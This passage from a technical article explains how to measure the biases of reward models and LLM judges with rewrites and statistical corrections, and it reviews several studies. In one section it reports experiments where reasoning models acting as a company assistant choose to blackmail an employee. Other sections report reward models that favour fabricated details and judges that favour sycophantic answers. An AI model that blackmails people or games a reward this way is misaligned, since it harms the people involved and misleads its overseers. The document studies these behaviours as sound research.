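Why not just report the 0.60 from the human edits? The rewriter's estimate was 0.95 on the 200 texts and 0.90 on the 5,000, which suggests that the attribute matters slightly more than usual in the 200. The correction uses this information, and it usually makes the estimate more precise as well. Its variance is

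Var(S)/N + Var(H − S)/n.

The first part is small because N is large. The second is small if the human edits and the rewrites have similar effects on the same text, even if one effect is consistently larger. If S and H both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the variance is 1/5,000 + 0.4/200 = 0.0022, the standard error is 0.047, and the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.64. With the human edits alone, the interval would run from 0.46 to 0.74. With the rewrites alone, it would run from 0.87 to 0.93, which is narrow but much too high.

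If the correlation is low, the correction adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this problem in the original method, whose intervals can be wider than those from the trustworthy labels alone. Its solution is to multiply S by a number λ wherever S appears. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human edits, and with λ = 1 it is the original correction. The variance is smallest when

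λ = Cov(H, S) / [Var(S) × (1 + n/N)],

which the evaluator can estimate from the 200 texts. Here are the standard errors for the example:

| Correlation between H and S | Human edits only (λ = 0) | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.071 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.068 |

When the correlation is 0.8, 200 human edits combined with the rewrites at the best λ are as informative as 520 human edits alone. When it is 0.3, the rewrites hardly help.

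This method assumes little about the rewriter. The rewriter makes the same average error in both samples, so the error cancels. This includes the error from the interaction that RATE leaves uncorrected, because the human edits keep the original's typos and so measure the effect on misspelt text. The method works with single-rewrite or double-rewrite estimates. The better choice is whichever correlates more closely with the human edits, which a pilot of 50 texts would roughly show. The evaluator should correct the ATT and the ATU separately, since the rewriter's errors often have opposite signs in the two.

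This correction assumes that the human edits are right. If the editors also tidy the text, or use a language model, the corrected estimate will have their errors instead. The 200 texts must also be a random sample. If the evaluator picks short reviews because they are quicker to edit, the gap they measure may not hold for long ones. At the rate Kaushik and colleagues paid, 200 edits would cost $130 and take about 17 hours. That seems worth paying for a result that will influence which reward model a developer uses.

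### Sampling the text from the model itself

When the original distribution is a language model's own output, the model can write texts with and without the attribute in its own style, so the evaluator doesn't need human editors. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter in experiments on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

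Macar and colleagues used scenarios in which a model acting as a company's assistant sometimes decides to blackmail an employee or to report wrongdoing. They wanted to know whether the model would be less likely to do so if its reasoning contained a sentence expressing, say, doubt or an ethical concern. Earlier researchers had tested questions like this by inserting a sentence into the reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written themselves, sentences from other models' reasoning, and sentences from the same model's reasoning on another run.

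They compared these with *resampling*. They cut the reasoning at the same place, had the model continue it many times, and kept the continuations whose next sentence expressed the intended meaning. The new sentence was therefore one the model might well have written at that point.

Inserted sentences from all three sources had effects close to zero on the final decision. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or the reporting. Macar and colleagues also looked at the text just after the new sentence. In the blackmail scenario, that text showed no reaction to 24.5% to 27.6% of the inserted sentences, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. The inserted sentences often didn't fit, and the model ignored them or quickly returned to its previous line of thought.

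Unnatural text can apparently hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. An evaluator who had tested only inserted sentences would have concluded that doubt and ethical concerns in the reasoning barely affect what the model does.

However, resampling doesn't isolate the attribute. The filter selects sentences that express doubt, but a sentence the model writes itself may also propose an alternative plan, and the plan, rather than the doubt, may change the decision. This could explain some of the larger effect. Resampling doesn't automatically produce a larger effect, though, since sentences about self-preservation had little effect whether Macar and colleagues inserted or resampled them.

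The same technique would work for a reward model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's definition of bias compares complete responses that a policy gives to one prompt. Resampling from partway through a response would hold more constant, because the responses would also share an opening. For example, the evaluator could keep the first two paragraphs of an answer, have the policy finish it 100 times, and compare the scores of endings that contain a list with the scores of those that don't. The policy would still have written all of the text being compared.

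Macar and colleagues name the amount of sampling required as the method's main limitation. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence they studied, and a rare attribute would need far more. The method also doesn't work for human text, because we can't ask the original writer to continue the same text a hundred times.

### Regression on unedited texts

The remaining option is to leave the texts alone and adjust for their differences statistically. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, does this in its style-controlled rankings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a strength β, and style control adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers:

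log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ × (style of A − style of B).

The coefficient γ is the estimated value of the style, and the strengths β show how the models compare with style held constant. An evaluator can do the same for a scorer by regressing its scores on the attribute and every other measured feature. This regression uses only original texts, so there is no shift to correct.

Adjusting for length with a regression brings back confounding. Suppose voters don't care about length but think a thorough answer is worth 2 points more, and that 70% of long answers are thorough, compared with 40% of short ones. A regression that includes length but not thoroughness will give an estimate of 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6 points for being long. The strengths β absorb each model's average thoroughness, but not the differences in thoroughness between one model's answers. A ranking that adjusts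 for length would therefore remove some of the credit a model earned for being thorough.

Adding features to the regression doesn't always improve the estimate. If the attribute is helpfulness, and helpful answers are longer because they contain more information, holding length constant removes part of the effect. Gat and colleagues give the same warning about the concepts that a rewriting prompt holds fixed.

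CEBaB's human edits provide a reference for testing regression directly. Abraham and D'Oosterlinck fitted a regression that predicts a classifier's output from a review's four aspect labels, then changed one label to estimate its effect. The regression's estimates came closer to those from the human edits than the naive comparison did. But they were generally no better than those from finding another review with the right labels, a method that had nearly twice the error of ChatGPT's edits in a later comparison by Gat and colleagues. Restaurant reviews are also a favourable case for regression, since the four aspects account for much of what a reviewer says. *MCCE* (2024) tests less favourable cases by hiding one or two of the four aspects from the methods it compares.

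Better data can remove some of the confounding. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) provides 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled responses each, labelled correct or incorrect by a verifiable standard. An evaluator could compare responses to the same prompt and include correctness in the regression, so that the effect of correctness isn't attributed to lists. Differences in clarity between correct answers could still confound the estimate, because clarity isn't labelled.

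Regression is probably most useful as a supplement to rewriting. In the earlier example with typos, RATE fell short of the true effect by g(v − m). Here g is how much typos change the attribute's effect, and v and m are the shares of misspelt words in the original and the rewrite. Counting typos gives v and m. Regressing the originals' scores on the attribute, the share of typos and the product of the two gives g as the coefficient on the product. With g = 1, v = 0.3 and m = 0, the correction adds 0.3 to RATE's 0.5, which gives the true effect of 0.8.

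This requires weaker assumptions than using the regression to estimate the whole effect. Suppose careless writers make more typos and also write worse reviews. That distorts b, the apparent effect of a typo, but it distorts g only if the link between typos and bad writing is stronger in reviews with the attribute than in reviews without it. For spelling, putting the typos back into both rewrites gives a cleaner estimate of g. For features that no program can restore, such as sarcasm, a regression on labelled originals may be the only practical way to find out whether the attribute's effect depends on them.

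## What the corrections change in findings about reward models and judges

Several research groups have used rewriting to find out what particular reward models and judges respond to. They corrected for the rewriter's changes to different degrees, so some of their conclusions are more reliable than others.

### How much of length bias comes from length

Researchers have often reported that reward models favour long answers. Reber and colleagues tested this by applying both the naive comparison and RATE to several top-performing models from RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The texts were film reviews, HelpSteer responses, and answers from ELI5, a long-form question-and-answer dataset. Because the reward models use different scales, the researchers reported every effect as Cohen's *d*, a difference in means divided by a standard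 deviation.

The naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation, because long answers also differ from short ones in other ways.

This matters for judging attempts to fix a reward model. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to remove several suspected biases of an earlier one, FsfairX, including length. According to the RATE estimates, NCSOFT's model improved on length less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Such a penalty could hide some of the remaining length bias. Suppose 70% of long answers are complex, compared with 20% of short ones. The naive difference for length is then the effect of length plus 0.5 times the effect of complexity, so a negative effect of complexity lowers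 it.

| Reward model | Effect of length | Effect of complexity | Naive difference for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Debiased | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The debiased model rewards length exactly as much as before, but it now gives complex answers lower scores. A developer who looked only at the last column would therefore think that the length bias had almost gone.

Another possible reason for RATE's smaller length estimates is that the rewriter changes length by less than it varies in the collection. Suppose a scorer adds 0.1 points per 100 words and nothing else affects the score. If the long and short originals differ by 400 words on average, but the long and short rewrites differ by only 100, the naive comparison gives 0.4 and RATE gives 0.1, even though there is no confounding. An evaluator can check for this by counting the words in both rewrites and reporting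 the effect per 100 words.

The same problem could work in the other direction for sentiment, because GPT-4o makes strong changes. It turned one review's "biggest disappointment" into "the most delightful surprise", which is probably a bigger difference than that between typical negative and positive reviews. Some rewrites also contradict themselves. One reviewer had given a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and called it the worst movie, and GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the score of 2. If a reward model penalises contradictions, these rewrites would make RATE's estimate for sentiment too low.

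So the naive comparison is a poor measure of length bias, and a drop in the bias it measures is poor evidence that a developer has reduced the real bias. It is less certain how much of the reported bias is an artifact, because that depends on how much longer the rewrites were.

### Whether people share the preference

A scorer's preference for lists or long answers is a fault only if it departs from what people want, so Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people the same pairs of responses as the scorers. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones), with 100 questions for each feature. The sycophancy questions stated an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

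GPT-4o wrote the answers. Following RATE, the researchers compared a rewrite that amplified the feature with a second rewrite that restored its original level. They always amplified first, so the estimated effect is closest to an ATU. Three people voted on each pair. The scorers were four reward models, all trained on Skywork's preference collection, and three language-model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

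The *skew rate*, the share of pairs in which the scorer preferred the amplified version, was 89.5% for structure and 60.1% for length. The *miscalibration rate*, the share in which the scorer disagreed with the majority of the three people, averaged 39.4% over all five features. For the reward models, it was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for structure, so people mostly agreed with the models' preference for lists. The judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

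The original answers were already machine-written, so rewriting them probably changed their style less than it would change the style of human writing. The rewriter also can't easily distort measured miscalibration, because the people and the scorers read the same two texts. Any disagreement between them is real, whatever else the rewriter changed.

The rewriter can still make the cause of a disagreement unclear. In one example of rewriting for length, the original answer was a single sentence saying that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions cortisol. A scorer might score it higher because it contains more information or because it contains more jargon.

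Skew rates are more fragile because they count which response scored higher but ignore by how much. Suppose a feature has no effect, but the first rewrite is always slightly tidier than the second. If the score differences follow a bell curve, a constant advantage of a quarter of their standard deviation produces a skew rate of 60%, while a skew rate of 89.5% would need 1.25 standard deviations. Leftover tidying could therefore explain the result for length much more easily than the one for structure. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for a single scorer with a skew rate of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%. This fits Reber and colleagues' finding that the effect of length shrinks after correction.

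The miscalibration rate also needs a baseline, because a majority of three votes is a noisy standard. If people split evenly between the two versions, a scorer whose choices are unrelated to theirs will disagree with them half the time, whether it picks the amplified version always, never or at random. A second panel of three people voting on the same pairs would show how often two human majorities disagree. The overall gap in skew rates is easier to interpret. If judges choose the sycophantic answer 80% of the time and people choose it 50% of the time, they must disagree on at least 30% of the pairs. This makes the judges' sycophancy one of the study's more convincing results.

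### Biases found by searching

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched for biases that nobody had listed in advance. They studied the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they wrote. For each of 20 topics, a language model read sampled responses with their scores and suggested attributes that might raise the score. They measured each attribute's effect, kept the most promising ones, had a language model propose variations on them, and repeated the process. They counted an attribute as a bias only if it raised the reward model's average score and lost more than half of its comparisons when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

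The search produced 17 candidates from seven topics, and 10 of them were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts. To pass, a candidate had to show an effect with at least two of the three rewriters. The test uses 2p₂, where p₁ < p₂ < p₃ are the three p-values, so a very small p-value from one rewriter is not enough. The results were also corrected for multiple tests.

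To save money, they compared each rewrite with the unedited response, not with a second rewrite that removes the attribute. For a response that already lacked the attribute, the second rewrite would have been a neutral one, and any habit that affected both rewrites equally would have cancelled. Without it, the measured effect is again τ + c, where τ is the attribute's true effect and c is the value of the rewriter's other changes, including any habits that all three rewriters share.

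Reber and colleagues found an error of this kind when they tested how length affects a sentiment classifier's scores. As length and positive sentiment became more correlated, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length grew more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate did not change. One possible reason is that rewriting makes a review's sentiment clearer. A long positive review would then score higher after it was shortened, and a short negative one would score lower after it was lengthened, so in both cases length would appear to lower the score.

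The search can make the problem worse. Each run tried about 320 attributes and kept those with the largest measured effects, so it favoured attributes for which the rewriter's other changes happened to raise the score. Testing on new prompts guards against results that were due to chance in the original sample, but it doesn't remove this bias, because the rewriter makes the same changes on the new prompts too.

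Two things suggest that c was not large enough to explain the results in general. First, the judge also evaluated the tidier text, which should have helped the rewrite, yet an attribute counted as a bias only if the judge rated the rewrite worse. Second, the researchers tested seven formatting changes on 512 prompts from a broad mixture, and the reward model favoured only one of them, bold text. If simply being edited earned a substantial bonus, more of the seven should have scored well.

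The bias towards triple spaces between words is probably real. During the search, triple spaces raised the score by 0.41 points on average, although the judge preferred them only 3% of the time. Since Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley–Terry model, 0.41 points corresponds to a 60% chance of preferring the text with triple spaces. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, only the spacing differs, so c is probably small. The bias appeared for most, but not all, conversational topics that called for plain text.

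The bias towards invented details is much larger. On questions about events that never happened, adding specific false details raised the score by 2.52 points, with a margin of 0.51. That corresponds to preferring the version with false details about 93% of the time, while the judge chose it only 15.6% of the time. Tidying is unlikely to explain an increase this large. The reward model may favour specific detail in general, without detecting that the event is fictitious, rather than falsehood itself. Adding equally specific true details to answers about real events would distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a language model trained against this reward model would get higher scores for making things up.

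The reward model's preference for lists on 64 synthetic how-to prompts, but not on the broad mixture, also seems real. Original answers that already contained lists would weaken the measured effect. But how-to answers probably contain lists more often than other answers do, so the effect would have disappeared on how-to prompts before it disappeared on the broad mixture.

This contrast suggests that the 89.5% skew rate Bharadwaj and colleagues found for structure may not generalise. They tested different reward models and used short questions from Chatbot Arena. A list may suit those questions better than it suits the tasks in a broad mixture.

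### Editing in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to limit the rewriter's influence without a second rewrite. The researchers trained a language model to compare two responses and name behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one higher. To test a proposed behaviour, a rewriter adds it to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

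With the same notation as before, adding the behaviour changes the score by τ + c, and removing it changes the score by −τ + c. The first is positive and the second is negative only if

τ > |c|.

A constant bonus for tidying can't pass the test alone, because it would raise both scores. If the rewriter's other changes shift the score by the same amount in both rewriting directions, any behaviour that passes has a true effect larger than that amount.

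The table shows how often explanations passed in both directions. The trained explainer here is a version of Qwen3-4B. "Predefined attributes" is an older method that chooses from a fixed list.

| Reward model | Predefined attributes | GPT-4o's explanations | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

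Training clearly helped, although most explanations still failed. It is less clear how many of the successful ones are correct. The researchers chose each pair because one response had outscored the other, and part of that gap may come from quirks of wording. An edit that disturbs those quirks would tend to raise the low score and lower the high one, whatever behaviour it was supposed to change. The researchers made random edits, which could have measured how often this happens, but they graded only the quality of those edits and not their effect on the score.

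The size of the two changes is also informative. In one example, a user asks how many legs a MacBook has, and the lower-scoring response says four. When the rewriter added a description of the computer's physical structure, the score rose by 5.734. When it removed the same behaviour from the better response, the score fell by only 0.688. If τ and c are the same for both responses, then

τ = (5.734 + 0.688)/2 = 3.21 and c = (5.734 − 0.688)/2 = 2.52.

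Almost half of the increase would then come from something other than the behaviour. The most likely source is that it is hard to describe a computer correctly and still claim that it has legs, so the edit may have fixed a wrong answer.

The same thing happens in a pair of responses to a question about why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response said, confusingly, that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but can't do so naturally. The rewriter was supposed to make it answer directly, and put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front. The score rose from 0.297 to 3.031, but the new opening is correct as well as direct. Removing the direct opening from the better response lowered its score by 1.312 points. That edit only moved the correct answer to the end, so the drop is the cleaner estimate of how much directness affects the score.

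Like the round-trip check, the two-way test misses side effects that reverse with the edit. An evaluator can use it to discard weak explanations but still has to read the edits behind the ones that pass.

### Training a scorer on rewrites

Some researchers have also used rewrites to repair the scorer. *RewardExplainer* looked for behaviours that passed the two-way test on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral-7B, it found six, including padding, polished wording and restating the user's details. GPT-4o then added such a behaviour to responses that people had rejected and left the preferred responses unchanged. Training on these pairs should teach the reward model that the behaviour doesn't make a response better.

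They trained on an equal mix of the new pairs and ordinary preference pairs, and compared this with training on ordinary pairs alone. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial tricks.

| Reward model | Before training | Ordinary pairs only | With rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
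| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

More than half of each improvement also came from training on ordinary pairs. The rewritten pairs added 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points.

Some of those extra points may come from the reward model learning to mark down text edited by GPT-4o, rather than from the targeted behaviours, because only the rejected responses had been through GPT-4o. The training data therefore contains the same shift between originals and rewrites. This risk is plausible because Huang and colleagues' work on search models showed that a scorer can learn a preference about machine-written text from its labels. Giving the preferred responses a neutral rewrite by GPT-4o would remove most of the cue.

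Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained scorers on pairs in which the response with the amplified feature lost. The average gap between how often scorers and people chose the amplified version (their skew rates) fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average miscalibration, the rate at which scorers and people disagreed over particular pairs, fell by only about a sixth, from 39.4% to 32.5%. A scorer can therefore learn to choose jargon less often without learning when it is appropriate. Performance on RewardBench held steady.

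### When the correct answer changes

Robustness benchmarks use rewriting for a different purpose. They take pairs in which one response is known to be better, transform the text, and check whether the scorer still picks that response. *reWordBench* transforms RewardBench examples in ways meant to preserve the meaning, or at least the ranking of the two responses. It found that accuracy often fell considerably, sometimes below the 50% expected from guessing.

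A fall in accuracy shows a flaw in the scorer only if the originally better response is still better after the rewrite. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three sentences. A paraphrase with four sentences keeps the meaning but breaks the rule, so a reward model that now prefers the other response is right, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. Similarly, extra spaces at the start of a line are harmless in prose but can stop a Python program from running.

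Let *f* be the share of pairs in which the transformation reverses the correct answer, and *a* the scorer's accuracy judged by the new correct answers. If its accuracy is the same on reversed and unreversed pairs, the benchmark will report

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f.

A scorer that is right 90% of the time before and after the transformation will appear to fall to 86% if the transformation reverses 5% of the correct answers, and to 74% if it reverses 20%. A scorer that is still right more than half the time can appear to fall below 50% only if more than half of the correct answers have reversed, which is very unlikely for a paraphrase. The worst results in *reWordBench* are therefore good evidence of a fault in the reward model, while a fall of a few points could come from labels that are no longer correct.

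An evaluator can settle the doubtful cases by having people compare a sample of the transformed pairs without seeing the original label, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for their rewrites. The fair measure is then accuracy on the pairs whose original label still holds. People should also be able to call a tie, because a transformation that damages the better response may leave the two equally good.

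The results also depend on which response the benchmark transforms. If the rewriter paraphrases both, the effects of its tidying mostly cancel, much as in RATE. If it paraphrases only the worse response, part of any fall in accuracy may come from the scorer favoring tidy text. That is still a fault, but a developer would fix it differently from errors caused by new wording.

### Correcting a panel of judges

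Evaluators often average the scores of several language-model judges, hoping the judges' mistakes will cancel, but they won't if all the judges like the same formatting. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses rewrites to find and reduce such shared preferences. It also proves, for a simple model of judging, that evaluators can't detect the problem from the judges' ordinary scores alone. If quality and formatting both make the scores rise and fall together, evaluators can't tell which pattern comes from quality and which from formatting, however many scores they collect.

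Their method changes a feature such as formatting or length while trying to leave the quality alone. The same judges score both versions. For each text, let x be the list of the judges' original scores and Δ the list of changes in their scores. Averaging the products of these changes over many pairs gives a matrix,

G = average of ΔΔᵀ,

which records which judges moved and whether they moved together. The method then adjusts the original scores:

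x̃ = x − α Gx / λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, a measure of the strongest shared movement, and α is between 0 and 1. Finally, it gives the judges weights that keep the differences between texts while penalising sensitivity to the edits.

Suppose there are two judges, and better formatting adds 2 points to the first judge's score and nothing to the second's. With α = 0.5, the method halves the first judge's scores and leaves the second's unchanged. If formatting instead adds 1 point to both scores and α = 1, the method subtracts the judges' average from each score. This would remove most of the information about quality along with the bias, because good answers also raise both scores. The method works best when the judges differ in how much they respond to formatting.

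Shin and Sala also bound the effect of errors in G:

error in the estimated direction ≤ 2 × (systematic error + sampling error) / (strength of the real effect).

Using more pairs reduces the sampling error but not the systematic error, which comes from noise in the judges' scores and from rewrites that change more than they should. Nobody can measure the systematic error directly, so an evaluator can't calculate the bound for a real panel. The bound still shows that more error is acceptable when rewrites have a strong effect on the intended feature than when the effect is subtle.

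They control rewrite error in three ways. Some edits are exact, such as adding markup or swapping the order of two responses. For the others, a program checks that each rewrite preserves what it should. They also use texts with known human scores to choose which kinds of edit to keep, so an edit that damaged quality would tend to make the panel less accurate and be dropped. An evaluator without human labels can't choose edits this way.

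*VoirDire* was tested against existing ways of combining judges on 12 datasets, using panels of 11 or 20 open models. Error here is the average distance from the human score.

| Dataset | Measure | Best existing method | *VoirDire* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Error, in stars | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| HelpSteer2 | Error, 0–4 scale | 0.981 | 0.951 |
| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Accuracy | 59.6% | 64.6% |
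| CivilComments (toxicity) | Accuracy | 74.7% | 73.9% |

The method beat the best existing method on 11 of the 12 datasets. It reduced error by 27% on Yelp, but by only 2.5% to 4.9% on the other five datasets with numerical scores. On three of the 12, the best setting was α = 0, so adjusting the scores didn't help and the method only reweighted the judges. Some of the advantage may come from the human labels used to choose the edits, because not all of the competing methods used labels in this way.

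Comparing an original with a single rewrite does less harm here than in the search for biases. If the rewriter also corrects the spelling, G includes the judges' response to spelling, which for many tasks the evaluator also wants to reduce. But the evaluator can't tell which feature the method has corrected.

Shin and Sala, for example, calibrated the panel on edits that made answers look more attractive, such as adding numbered sections or icons, and tested it on answers with added references. This gave 91% to 103% of the improvement they got by calibrating on added references. They suggest that judges respond to different superficial features in overlapping ways. Another possibility is that both sets of edits contain the same side effects of rewriting, and that the method learned to discount those. Shin and Sala note that the test rewrites can also rephrase or expand the original answer.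 Calibrating on neutral rewrites alone would test this explanation. If most of the improvement remained, the panel had been responding more to the rewriting than to the icons or references.
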